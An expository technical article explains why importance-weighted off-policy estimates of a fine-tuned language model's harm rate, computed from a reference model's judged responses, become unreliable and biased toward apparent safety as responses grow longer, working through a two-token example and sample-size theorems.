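# Estimating a fine-tuned language model's harm from its reference model's outputs

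## The task: estimating a fine-tuned model's harm from a reference model's responses

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how one decision-making system behaves, based on records of what another system did. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The methods matter most where trying out a new policy is expensive or dangerous, and *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists healthcare and education among the fields that use them. A language model is also a policy, because for each prompt (the situation) it gives every possible whole response (the action) a probability.

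Suppose a developer has a language model that people already use, called the reference model, and a collection of its responses. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new data or towards a new objective. The resulting model has the same vocabulary but somewhat different probabilities. Before releasing it, the developer wants to know how often it gives harmful responses, and whether it does so more often than the reference model. The developer could run the new model and read its responses. Off-policy evaluation instead tries to estimate the answer from the reference model's responses, weighting each one according to how likely the new model is to write it.

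### Prompts, judge and harm rate

A prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution, such as a month of user requests. The reference model produces response y with probability π₀(y | x), and the fine-tuned model produces it with probability π(y | x). A judge, either a person or a classifier, sets h(x, y) = 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harm rate H(π) is the probability that the judge marks the fine-tuned model's response to a random prompt as harmful, and H(π₀) is the same probability for the reference model. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) sets up language model evaluation in the same terms, except that its human rater may give any numerical score.

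A harm rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge and prompts were used to measure it. A model can have a tiny harm rate on ordinary traffic and a large one on prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful responses. If the judge misses half the harm, reweighting the responses won't correct the estimate.

The fine-tuned model must satisfy H(π) ≤ H(π₀), so it should be no more harmful than the model it came from. Another sensible requirement is to keep harm below a threshold that the user fixes in advance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, where they fine-tune models towards what human raters prefer while limiting a separate measure of harm. If there isn't enough evidence that the new model stays below the threshold, their algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer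 may go back to the base model. Comparing with the reference uses the reference's harm rate as the threshold, which makes sense when people have already decided they can live with that rate. It also adds little work, since H(π₀) is just the share of the reference's responses that the judge marked harmful, though H(π) is harder to estimate.

### Why anyone would reuse old responses

Estimating the fine-tuned model's harm would be just as easy if the judge had marked that model's own responses. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* that when there is feedback on the model being evaluated, a simple frequency is an unbiased estimate. So the only reasons to work from another model's responses are cost and danger.

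The most common motivation is the price of labels. Developers who align a model with human feedback ordinarily collect a new dataset after each round, and Bhargava and colleagues ask whether developers could evaluate the new model with the feedback they already have. Xiang and colleagues add that human annotation is slow and models change quickly, so the available labels tend to describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

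A developer also usually has more than one candidate to evaluate, since a training run can produce dozens of saved versions. Paying a judge to read a few thousand responses from each gets expensive. With one labelled set of reference responses, the developer only has to compute importance weights for each further candidate. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018), a set of lecture slides on importance sampling, describes the general case, in which one sample, judged once, can be used for many target distributions.

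Another reason to reuse a reference model's responses is reluctance to run an untested model at all. This matters most when the model acts in the world. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns language models that take sequences of actions, defines the goal as estimating a new model's performance without running it in the real environment. The concern is much weaker for ordinary text, because a developer can run an unreleased model on a private machine and show the output only to the judge. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, observe that standard off-policy evaluation assumes nobody can run the new policy, whereas with language models, generating text is cheap and expert grading is expensive. Even the method of Xiang and colleagues requires a large batch of unlabelled responses from the new model. For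 text, the main reasons for reuse are therefore the cost of judging and the number of candidate models.

### How a response gets its weight

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response of T tokens is the product of these token probabilities:

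π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If the two tokens of a short response had probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the response has probability 0.1.

Scoring a response that already exists requires no new text. An evaluator feeds the prompt and the finished response through the model and reads off the probability of each token that is actually there, a procedure called teacher forcing. Doing this with both models gives a token ratio at each position t:

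ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

The product of all the token ratios is the sequence weight w = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). A weight of 4 means the fine-tuned model is four times as likely as the reference to write that response, and a weight of 0.5 means it is half as likely. The product of several hundred probabilities can be too small for a computer to represent, so evaluators add their logarithms instead. Landesberg and Narayan therefore write the weight as exp(log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)).

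All this requires accurate probabilities from both models. Xiang and colleagues note that users who reach a model only through an interface often cannot get them, though a developer who fine-tuned its own model can. Probabilities that are available may still be inaccurate. One of the models Landesberg and Narayan tested was a clone of the model that had produced the responses, so every weight should have been 1. The weights they computed were so uneven that the sample was equivalent to only about 26% of its nominal size. They warn that the reliability of such probabilities depends on how the provider implemented the interface.

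### The identity behind importance sampling

Importance sampling is the technique of averaging outcomes multiplied by their weights, so that samples from one distribution estimate a mean under another. It rests on a piece of algebra that takes three lines. For a single prompt x, the fine-tuned model's harm rate is a sum over every possible response:

Σ π(y | x) × h(x, y)

Multiply and divide each term by π₀(y | x), which changes nothing so long as π₀(y | x) is not zero:

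Σ π₀(y | x) × [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] × h(x, y)

The bracket is the sequence weight w. And a sum of π₀(y | x) times some quantity is, by definition, the average of that quantity over the reference model's responses. Writing E_π and E_π₀ for averages over the two models' responses, and averaging over prompts as well:

H(π) = E_π[h] = E_π₀[w × h]

Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, derive the same identity for an arbitrary function in place of h. Two special cases are useful here. Putting h = 1 everywhere gives E_π₀[w] = 1, so the weights of the reference's responses must average 1, which gives an evaluator something to check. And subtracting the reference's own harm rate gives

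H(π) − H(π₀) = E_π₀[(w − 1) × h]

so a single weighted average over the old responses also gives the change in harm, which is what the requirement H(π) ≤ H(π₀) is about.

With n reference responses in hand, the natural estimate replaces the average over all possible responses by the average over the sample:

plain estimate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ) / n

Statisticians also call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn is exactly H(π).

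### A two-token example

As a toy example, suppose each token in a response is either "risky" or "safe". At each position, the reference model generates the risky token with probability 0.1 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.2, regardless of the earlier tokens. The judge marks a response as harmful if its first two tokens are both risky. The reference model's harm rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the fine-tuned model's is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is four times as high.

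For responses of exactly two tokens there are only four possibilities:

| Response | Reference probability | Fine-tuned probability | Weight | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky, risky | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | yes |
| risky, safe | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.78 | no |
| safe, risky | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.78 | no |
| safe, safe | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.79 | no |

Only the harmful response contributes to the average of w × h. It makes up 1% of the reference model's responses and counts for 4 each time, so the average is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. This equals the fine-tuned model's harm rate, which is four times the reference model's.

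### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The plain estimate has an awkward habit. If an evaluator draws a single response and it happens to be the harmful one, the estimate is 4, which is not a possible value for a probability. A common alternative divides by the total weight instead of by the number of responses:

self-normalised estimate = (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

This version, also known as the Hájek estimator, always lies between 0 and 1, but it is biased. With n = 1, the weight cancels and the estimate is just h, which averages 0.01 over the reference's responses. That is the reference model's harm rate rather than the fine-tuned model's. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, describes the estimator as biased but consistent, with a variance that can be much lower than the plain estimator's.

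How much lower the variance is depends on the case. For two-token responses, it is 0.158/n for the plain estimate and about 0.149/n for the self-normalised estimate, using an approximation that Owen gives, which is a reduction of 6%. Nearly all of the variance comes from how many harmful responses the sample happens to contain, and dividing by the total weight does little to reduce that part.

### Measuring the distance between the two models

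Evaluators also need a single number for how far fine-tuning has moved the model. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), written L here. It is the average, over the fine-tuned model's responses, of the natural logarithm of the sequence weight:

L = E_π[log w]

L is measured in nats. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. Because log w is the sum of the log token ratios, L is the sum of the contributions from each token position. In the example, each position contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044 nats, so a two-token response has L ≈ 0.089.

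This quantity is familiar from reinforcement learning fine-tuning, where the training objective often includes a penalty on it. Chittepu and colleagues also cap it to keep the new model close to the reference. But developers can leave the penalty out, as Fakoor and colleagues did in all their experiments, so an evaluator cannot assume that L is small just because one model was fine-tuned from the other.

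### What the reference model must be able to write

The algebra above divided by π₀(y | x), so it fails for any response that the reference cannot produce. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, require π₀(y | x) to be above zero wherever π(y | x) is, a condition they call full support. They show that without it, the plain estimate on average leaves out the expected reward from actions that the logging policy (here, the reference model) could not take. If we replace reward with harm, which is never negative, missing support can only lower the plain estimate. A fine-tuned model that has learned an entirely new way of being harmful will therefore look safer than it is, and collecting more reference responses will not help.

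Owen shows that, for the plain estimate, the reference model only needs to be able to produce the responses that are both harmful and possible for the fine-tuned model, since all others contribute zero. For the self-normalised estimate, it must be able to produce every response the fine-tuned model might write, because harmless responses also enter the denominator. The plain estimate's weaker condition is little help in practice, because a developer who could list the harmful responses that matter would have little need for the estimate.

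A language model satisfies full support if responses are sampled directly from its softmax output, because the softmax function gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, and so every response has one too. But few people sample this way. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) traces the poor quality of purely sampled text to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, which are individually improbable but together come up too often. It proposes nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, as a remedy. As *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines them, top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. Both methods rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens to sum to one and give every other token a probability of exactly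 zero, so full support can fail.

In the example, the plain estimate can miss all of the harm even when the developer samples both models with the same setting. Suppose that setting is p = 0.85. In the reference model, the safe token alone has probability 0.9, which exceeds the threshold, so the software discards the risky token. In the fine-tuned model, the safe token has probability 0.8, which falls short of the threshold, so both tokens stay in and the harm rate is still 0.04. Every reference response is "safe, safe", so the judge marks none of them as harmful, and the plain estimate is 0 however many responses the developer collects.

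The weights should average 1, so a lower average is a warning sign, provided the evaluator computes them from the distribution that the software sampled from. The reference then writes "safe, safe" with probability 1 and the fine-tuned model writes it with probability 0.64, so every weight is 0.64. The missing 0.36 is the probability that the fine-tuned model writes something the reference cannot, which Sachdeva and colleagues call the support divergence. Self-normalising would hide the shortfall by rescaling the weights to average 1. Using the reference's raw probabilities from before the cut is an easy mistake that would also obscure it, giving a weight of 0.79 instead of 0.64.

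*Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, where the same mismatch arises, describes two remedies. One is to record which tokens survived the cut at each step and restrict the new model to those tokens. That may be acceptable for training, but in evaluation it gives the harm rate of a fine-tuned model that can never choose a token outside the reference's shortlist, which is not a model anyone will release. The other remedy is to turn off the cut when sampling, with p = 1, no limit on k and a temperature of 1 (temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities). This restores full support for new responses, but old logs from a product that used top-p sampling still lack the responses that the cut excluded.

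### Unbiased, accurate, guaranteed

If full support holds and the probabilities are right, the plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the fine-tuned model's true harm. But a developer has only one sample, and the estimate from that sample can be far from the true value.

For 100 two-token responses from the reference model in the example, the plain estimate is 0.04 times the number of harmful ones. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, none are harmful and the estimate is 0. Occasional samples with two or three harmful responses, which give 0.08 or 0.12, make up for this on average. Unbiasedness guarantees only this average, and the estimate's accuracy at a practical sample size depends on its variance. Here the variance is about four times what the developer would get from judging the same number of the fine-tuned model's own responses (0.158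 against 0.038, each divided by n), so the developer needs about four times as many old responses as new ones for the same accuracy. That is tolerable, but the example is very mild, with only two tokens and a doubling of one probability. Adding more tokens leaves both harm rates unchanged, since only the first two tokens decide harm, but the weight is multiplied by a ratio for every token, and its variance grows with each one.

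To guarantee a level of safety, the developer needs a high-confidence upper limit on the harm rate. This is a number computed from the data that falls below the true rate with probability at most δ, where δ might be 5%. The plain estimate doesn't qualify, because with the sample of 100 it falls below the true rate 37% of the time. Adding a margin proportional to the spread of the data doesn't fix this. When the sample contains no harmful responses, every weighted outcome is zero, so the spread and the margin are zero too. The estimate of the reference's own harm rate is also zero on that sample, so the comparison shows no increase in harm when the true increase is fourfold. A valid limit requires knowledge from outside the sample about how large the weights on harmful responses can be, because a sample without harmful responses gives no information about their weights.

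## Why importance weights break down as responses get longer

Suppose the two models in the example write T tokens per response, but the judge's score still depends only on the first two. At ordinary response lengths, the ratios for the remaining tokens alone make the plain estimate unusable.

### Small differences in each token multiply

The log of the sequence weight is the sum of the log token ratios. In the example, each risky token adds log 2, or about 0.69, and each safe token subtracts about 0.12. Replacing one safe token with a risky one multiplies the weight by 2.25, and replacing ten multiplies it by more than 3,000. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, gives this sensitivity to a few tokens as a reason for not using the raw product of token ratios.

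*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the token ratios vary independently, the variance of this sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Its standard deviation therefore grows with the square root of the length. Because the weight is the exponential of the sum, moderate differences in the sum become very large differences in the weight. For 500-token responses from the reference model, the log weight has a standard deviation of about 5.4, so a response one standard deviation above the mean has about 50,000 times the weight of a response one standard deviation below it.

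The mean squared weight grows the same way. The squared token ratio averages 0.1 × 2² + 0.9 × (8/9)² = 10/9 over the reference model's tokens. With independent tokens, these averages multiply, so the mean squared weight is (10/9)^T, which is about 37,600 at 100 tokens. The mean weight is still 1, so nearly all of that figure is variance.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. Write χ²ₜ for the variance of the token ratio at position t, averaged over the text the reference model might have written so far (statisticians call this a chi-square divergence). If the ratios are independent across positions, the variance of the sequence weight is

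(1 + χ²₁) × (1 + χ²₂) × … × (1 + χ²_T) − 1

In the example every χ²ₜ is 1/9. Token ratios in real text are not independent, so the formula is only a guide for real models, but a response's weight is still exactly the product of its token ratios. *VESPO* (2026) also concludes that the variance grows exponentially with length and calls naive importance sampling impractical for that reason.

This can happen even when the two models are very similar. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) consider a training program and a text-generating program that run the same model with slightly different arithmetic. They warn that small discrepancies accumulate over long agent transcripts until the weights span several orders of magnitude and a few samples dominate the average. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports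 that the product of per-token probability ratios falls outside any fixed interval for most responses of a few hundred tokens, and that one filter based on this product rejected 95% of responses.

### How many reference responses are enough

A typical response from the fine-tuned model has a log weight near L, the KL divergence, so the fine-tuned model is about exp(L) times as likely as the reference to write it. Such responses make up most of what the fine-tuned model writes but only about one part in exp(L) of what the reference writes. An evaluator who draws far fewer than exp(L) reference responses will probably see none of them.

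*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) turns this argument into a two-part theorem. Theorem 1.1 covers the plain estimate of the average of any function f of the response, and here f is the judge's verdict h. The probabilities on the right-hand sides below are over responses from the fine-tuned model.

For a sample larger than exp(L), write n = exp(L + t) with t ≥ 0. Then

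average absolute error ≤ ‖f‖ × ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w > L + t/2) )

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the fine-tuned model. For a harm verdict this is the square root of the harm rate, or 0.2 in the example.

For a sample smaller than exp(L), write n = exp(L − t). Then for any number a between 0 and 1,

P(average weight in the sample ≥ a) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2) / a

The weights should average 1. If the sample is much too small and the fine-tuned model rarely writes responses with log weights well below L, the average will almost certainly be below 1.

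Both halves contain a probability that log w lies far from L. When log w is concentrated, so that its typical fluctuation s is small compared with L, those probabilities vanish quickly and the two halves give nearly the same sample size. A sample of exp(L + a few s) is then enough, and a sample of exp(L − a few s) is too small. Longer responses help in this one respect, because L grows in proportion to length while s grows only with the square root of length.

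*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives the lower limit differently. The KL divergence between n weights that add up to 1 and equal weights is at most log n, reached when one response has all the weight. So n reference responses cannot represent a model whose divergence from the reference is much more than log n, however the evaluator weights them.

In the example, L is 0.0444 nats per token, which gives these figures:

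| Tokens | L (nats) | exp(L) | Mean squared weight | Typical weight of a reference response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 85 | 37,600 | 0.026 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 4.4 billion | 7.6 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

By this rule, an evaluator needs about 85 reference responses if each is 100 tokens long and more than 4 billion if each is 500 tokens long, so importance weighting becomes infeasible for responses of only a few paragraphs.

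The figure of 85 is a rough estimate. At 100 tokens the log weight fluctuates by about 3.2 under the fine-tuned model, which is large compared with 4.4, so the theorem only places the requirement somewhere between a few responses and a few thousand. A batch of 85 would also contain fewer than one harmful response on average. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, because an estimate of a small quantity can have a small absolute error and still be useless.

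At 500 tokens the exponential is a better guide, but it still gives the number of responses at which the estimate starts to work, which is too few for an accurate estimate. In the example, direct calculation shows that the average weight would typically be about 0.4 with 4.4 billion reference responses, and that raising it to 0.9 would take about 10¹⁵.

### Why the variance overstates the requirement

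A more familiar way to choose a sample size is to compute the variance of the weights and collect enough responses to bring the standard error down. At 500 tokens this would demand at least 7.6 × 10²² responses, and far more for any real precision. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the variance can exaggerate the need, using what turns out to be the running example in general form. They compare two binomial distributions with N trials and success probabilities p and r. The KL divergence gives a requirement of about exp(N × H), and the variance gives exp(N × V), where

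H = r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

V = log( r²/p + (1 − r)²/(1 − p) )

V is never smaller than H. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.2, H = 0.0444 and V = log(10/9) = 0.105, which are the two growth rates in the table.

The gap comes from extremely rare responses. At 500 tokens, the responses that contribute most to the mean squared weight have about 180 risky tokens. The fine-tuned model's responses average 100, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵ has 180 or more. An estimate can be accurate even if the sample contains none of these responses. This is why Sanz-Alonso treats a small mean squared error as sufficient but not necessary for importance sampling to succeed.

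*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) seems to contradict this by proving that, in some settings, the sample size must grow as fast as the mean squared weight. The proof assumes that the weight's variance under the target distribution is less than the square of its mean. In the running example that condition fails from five tokens onwards, so the smaller requirement based on L is the relevant one, though at 500 tokens even that is too large to be practical.

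### When L differs between prompts

The example has a single L, but a real fine-tuned model may match the reference exactly on one prompt and differ greatly on another, and its responses vary in length. The theorem still applies if each draw is a prompt together with its response. The prompt's probability is the same for both models, so it cancels in the weight. L is then an average over prompts, and the differences between prompts become part of the fluctuation s.

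exp(L) is therefore a poor guide to how many reference responses are needed. Suppose half the prompts lead to 100-token responses and half to 500-token ones. The average L is 13.3, and exp(13.3) is about 610,000. That many reference responses are enough for the short half but miss nearly all of the long half's weight, so the plain estimate will typically recover at most about half of the true harm. The problem persists as responses get longer, because the gap between the two groups grows with L.

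The same thing would happen if fine-tuning had changed the model only on certain topics. An average over all prompts could then be reassuringly small even though the evaluator had far too few responses to the prompts where the model had changed most, and where new harm might well appear.

### Why the plain estimate errs towards safety

The plain estimate is nearly always too low, even though its huge variance might suggest that it would be much too high about as often as much too low.

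Over the reference model's tokens, the log token ratio averages 0.1 × 0.69 − 0.9 × 0.12, or about −0.037. Over 500 tokens the sum is about −18, so a typical reference response has a weight of about e⁻¹⁸, or roughly one hundred-millionth. Only about one response in 1,400 has a weight above 1. The average weight is still exactly 1, because a few very rare responses have enormous weights. About half of the fine-tuned model's responses contain 100 or more risky tokens, so such responses carry about half the total weight, but the reference model produces one only about once in 55 billion responses.

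Suppose the developer has 10,000 reference responses of 500 tokens each. About 100 of them will be harmful, which is plenty for estimating the reference's own harm rate of 0.01. But their weights are tiny, so more than nine times in ten, the plain estimate of the fine-tuned model's harm rate will be below 0.001, and usually far below. The estimated change in harm is then about −0.01, and the developer would conclude that fine-tuning had removed nearly all the harm when it had quadrupled the harm rate.

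The true harm rate makes little difference to how far the plain estimate falls short. If the judge marked every response as harmful, the fine-tuned model's harm rate would be 1, but the plain estimate would equal the average weight, which is typically around 0.005 for 10,000 responses.

The plain estimate is still unbiased, but its average over all batches reaches 0.04 only because of batches so rare that an evaluator will almost certainly never see one. About one in 5.5 million batches of 10,000 responses contains a response with 100 or more risky tokens. If the judge marks that response as harmful, the estimate for the batch jumps to at least 440,000, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

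The usual error bar can't be used to detect this failure, since it is computed from the same tiny weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate this with two binomial distributions of 100 trials each, with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.7. They estimated the average of a function that always equals 1, so the correct answer was 1. As the sample grew to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, which falsely suggested that the estimate had converged.

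Underestimates are less dangerous when researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate a reward than when they use it to estimate harm. If the reward is never negative, an estimate that is too low makes a new policy look worse than it is, so the cautious choice is to keep the old one. Underestimating harm makes the new model look safe enough to release.

### What the self-normalised estimate does instead

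Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate from falling toward zero just because all the weights are small. If the judge marks every response as harmful, this self-normalised estimate is correctly 1. But the few sampled responses with the largest weights now determine the estimate, and they may look nothing like what the fine-tuned model writes.

In a sample of 10,000 responses of 500 tokens, the response with the largest weight typically has about 77 risky tokens, compared with an average of 50 for the reference model and 100 for the fine-tuned model. About 2.3% of responses with 77 risky tokens start with two of them, while the fine-tuned model's true harm rate is 4%. So even on average, the estimate falls between the two models' harm rates. In any one sample, a handful of responses carry most of the weight. The estimate is usually close to zero because none of them is harmful,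 but occasionally one is and the estimate is very high.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang cite earlier work on the extreme case, in which the largest normalised weight approaches 1 unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension of the problem. When that weight is close to 1, the self-normalised estimate depends almost entirely on the verdict on one response.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's Theorem 1.2 shows that self-normalising leaves the required sample size at about exp(L). For n = exp(L + t), let

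ε = ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w > L + t/2) )^(1/2)

The probability that the error reaches 2‖f‖ε/(1 − ε) is then at most 2ε. For n = exp(L − t), the estimate fails on a function that equals 1 for responses with log w ≤ L − t/2 and 0 for the rest. The function's true average is the probability that the fine-tuned model writes a response with such a low weight, which is small when log w is concentrated. Yet with probability at least 1 − e^(−t/2), every sampled response has a weight that low, so the self-normalised estimate is exactly 1.

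Swapping the 1s and 0s turns this into a harm evaluation that makes a harmful model look safe. Suppose the judge marks a 500-token response as harmful if it has 92 or more risky tokens. The fine-tuned model's harm rate is then about 83%, but by the theorem, the self-normalised estimate from 10,000 reference responses is exactly zero with probability at least 99.8%.

The self-normalised estimate can also be too high. This tends to happen when harm is more common among low-weight responses, perhaps because fine-tuning has taught the model to avoid harmful responses. Unlike the plain estimate, the self-normalised estimate has no fixed direction of error, and the evaluator cannot tell whether it is too high or too low without knowing how harm and weight are related in responses missing from the sample.

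### Why reweighting states does not help with text

Reinforcement learning researchers have long known about this problem. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named it the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, where the horizon is the number of steps in a sequence of decisions. They noted that self-normalising the weights does not generally prevent the exponential growth. Their remedy is to weight the states, or situations, in which decisions occur instead of whole sequences of decisions.

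One example is an agent that moves around a circle of states. The old policy mostly steps clockwise, and the new policy steps anticlockwise with the same probability that the old one steps clockwise. The weight of a whole walk is a product of one ratio per step, so it soon becomes useless as the walk gets longer. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often. Estimating the average reward per step therefore only requires correcting for the choice made at each visit, so each weight is a single ratio however long the walk is.

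In general the two policies visit states at different rates, and the evaluator also has to estimate the ratio between those rates. In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, the method was nearly as accurate as running the new policy, and its accuracy improved with longer sequences, while that of ordinary importance sampling got worse. One set of experiments used 200 sequences of 400 steps, an average of about 40 visits per state. The method depends on such repeated visits because they let it pool many different histories that led to the same state.

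Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that the weight for a state and action is the average of the sequence weights over all the histories that end in that state and action. This averaging reduces the variance.

In text, the next token depends on the prompt and everything written so far, so the state is the whole prefix, as Han and Hu set out. Only one history leads to a given prefix, so there is nothing to average over, and the state weight is the product of the token ratios up to that point. Zhang and colleagues also derive this result, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it in its analysis. Reweighting prefixes therefore produces the same weights the evaluator was trying to avoid.

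Liu, Bacon and Brunskill assume in their results for long horizons that the process keeps returning to the same regions of its state space. The model never returns to an earlier prefix, because each token makes the text longer. Separate responses to the same prompt may share their first few words, but they soon diverge. In the running example, there are already more than a million possible prefixes of 20 tokens.

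An evaluator could try to merge prefixes that seem equivalent, or keep only the most recent tokens. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) analyses weights based only on recent history. These weights give consistent estimates if the two policies overlap enough and the influence of the past fades quickly, though the error shrinks more slowly than usual as data accumulate. The second condition fails when a judge reads the complete response, because an instruction in the opening sentence can still matter just as much at the end.

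Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, study what they call a discrete tree, where the state is the entire history and the reward comes only at the end, as with text. They prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. The bound is a sum over steps of the squared importance weight so far times the uncertainty that the environment adds at that step.

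For text, most of these terms are zero, because adding a chosen token to a prefix always produces the same result. The remaining terms come from variation between prompts and any randomness in the judge's verdict on a finished response. If human raters disagree about the same response, that disagreement is multiplied by the squared sequence weight, and no unbiased estimate can avoid this without further assumptions. If the judge is a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same response, the verdict term disappears. Jiang and Li's result then allows a better estimate, but only if the evaluator can already predict harm accurately from the prompt and the text so far.

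### When later tokens can be left out

An evaluator can sometimes drop most of the ratios without biasing the estimate. Given any prefix, the product of the later token ratios averages exactly 1 over the reference model's continuations, so if the later tokens cannot affect the outcome, their ratios only add noise. Reinforcement learning researchers use this fact in per-decision (or step-wise) importance sampling, which weights the reward at each step only by the ratios up to that step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill note that the method relies on earlier rewards not depending on later decisions.

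The running example is an ideal case because the first two tokens determine whether a response is judged harmful. At 100 tokens, the variance of the plain estimate is about 4,900/n with all the ratios included, but 0.158/n with only the first two. The lower variance is the same as for two-token responses and does not grow with response length. With only those two ratios, a sample of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.004 on a harm rate of 0.04.

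The same approach works when harm occurs at different points in different responses, so long as nothing later can undo it. If the judge marks a response as harmful whenever it contains a particular password, the evaluator can stop multiplying at the end of the password's first appearance. Responses without the password contribute zero and need no weight. Stopping early helps more when the password tends to appear near the start, and helps little when it tends to appear around token 400.

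Dropping ratios can increase the variance when there are rewards at several steps. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill construct a two-step problem in which the variance is 0.12 with full weights and 0.2448 with per-decision weights, because the errors at the two steps no longer partly cancel. With a single verdict there is only one term, so dropping irrelevant ratios cannot increase the variance.

Per-decision weighting doesn't help with most judges of harm, because they read the whole response. A dangerous instruction may be a quotation that the model later rebuts, and a harmless-looking list of chemicals may become a recipe in the last paragraph. Han and Hu describe text generation as giving a reward only at the token that ends the response. Per-decision weighting then multiplies that reward by every token's ratio, which is the same as using the full sequence weight.

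Leaving out the later ratios biases the estimate. Suppose the judge in the example marks a response as harmful only if the first two tokens and the last token are all risky. The reference model's harm rate is then 0.1³ = 0.001 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.2³ = 0.008. An evaluator who keeps only the first two ratios gives each harmful response a weight of 4, so the estimate averages 0.004, half the true rate. Adding the last token's ratio would remove the bias in this example because the tokens are independent. In real text, every token in between can change the last token's probabilities, so the evaluator has to keep all the ratios.

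## Measuring the weights on real models

Most judges of harm read whole responses, so reweighting only works if the two models are close over a whole response. In the running example, the KL divergence L is 22.2 nats at 500 tokens, but that figure comes from invented token probabilities. A developer can measure L for a real pair of models before anyone judges a response.

### Estimating the KL divergence

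The direct way to estimate L is to sample responses from the fine-tuned model, score each one with both models and average the log weights, which vary far less than the weights. For 500-token responses from the fine-tuned model in the example, the log weights have a standard deviation of about 7.3, so 100 responses give L with a standard error of about 0.7 nats. An estimate within two standard errors of the truth would put exp(L), roughly the number of reference responses that reweighting needs, between 1 billion and 20 billion, which is precise enough to rule out reweighting. The developer has to run the fine-tuned model but doesn't need anyone to judge the responses.

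A developer can usually estimate L with less noise by using each model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. These give the exact divergence at each position, so the estimate doesn't rely on the single token drawn. The developer adds up the divergences over each response, then averages the totals over responses. In the example, every position contributes exactly 0.0444 nats, so one response would be enough. In real text, the contribution depends on the words so far, so the developer still needs a varied set of prompts and responses.

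Training logs often contain a KL figure, but it may not be an estimate of L. Fakoor and colleagues store only the probability of the token drawn, and estimate the divergence per token with a common shortcut, the average of log ρₜ + 1/ρₜ − 1. This estimate is unbiased if the tokens come from the fine-tuned model, but during training they come from an older copy of the model. In their example, two possible tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the new model and 0.5 each in the old one. The true divergence is 0.368 nats, but the shortcut averages 1.267 over the old model's tokens.

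In the running example, the shortcut errs in the other direction, averaging 0.026 nats per token over the reference model's tokens instead of 0.044. For 500 tokens, that gives 12.9 nats instead of 22.2, and a required sample of about 400,000 instead of 4.4 billion. The shortcut closely matches the correct value only when the two models are nearly identical.

A developer could also try to estimate L by reweighting reference responses, because the average of w × log w over the reference's responses equals L. This fails for the same reason as the harm estimate. With 10,000 reference responses of 500 tokens, the estimate is typically around 0.01 nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using such estimates to check importance sampling, since the estimates themselves rely on importance sampling.

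### From nats per token to sample size

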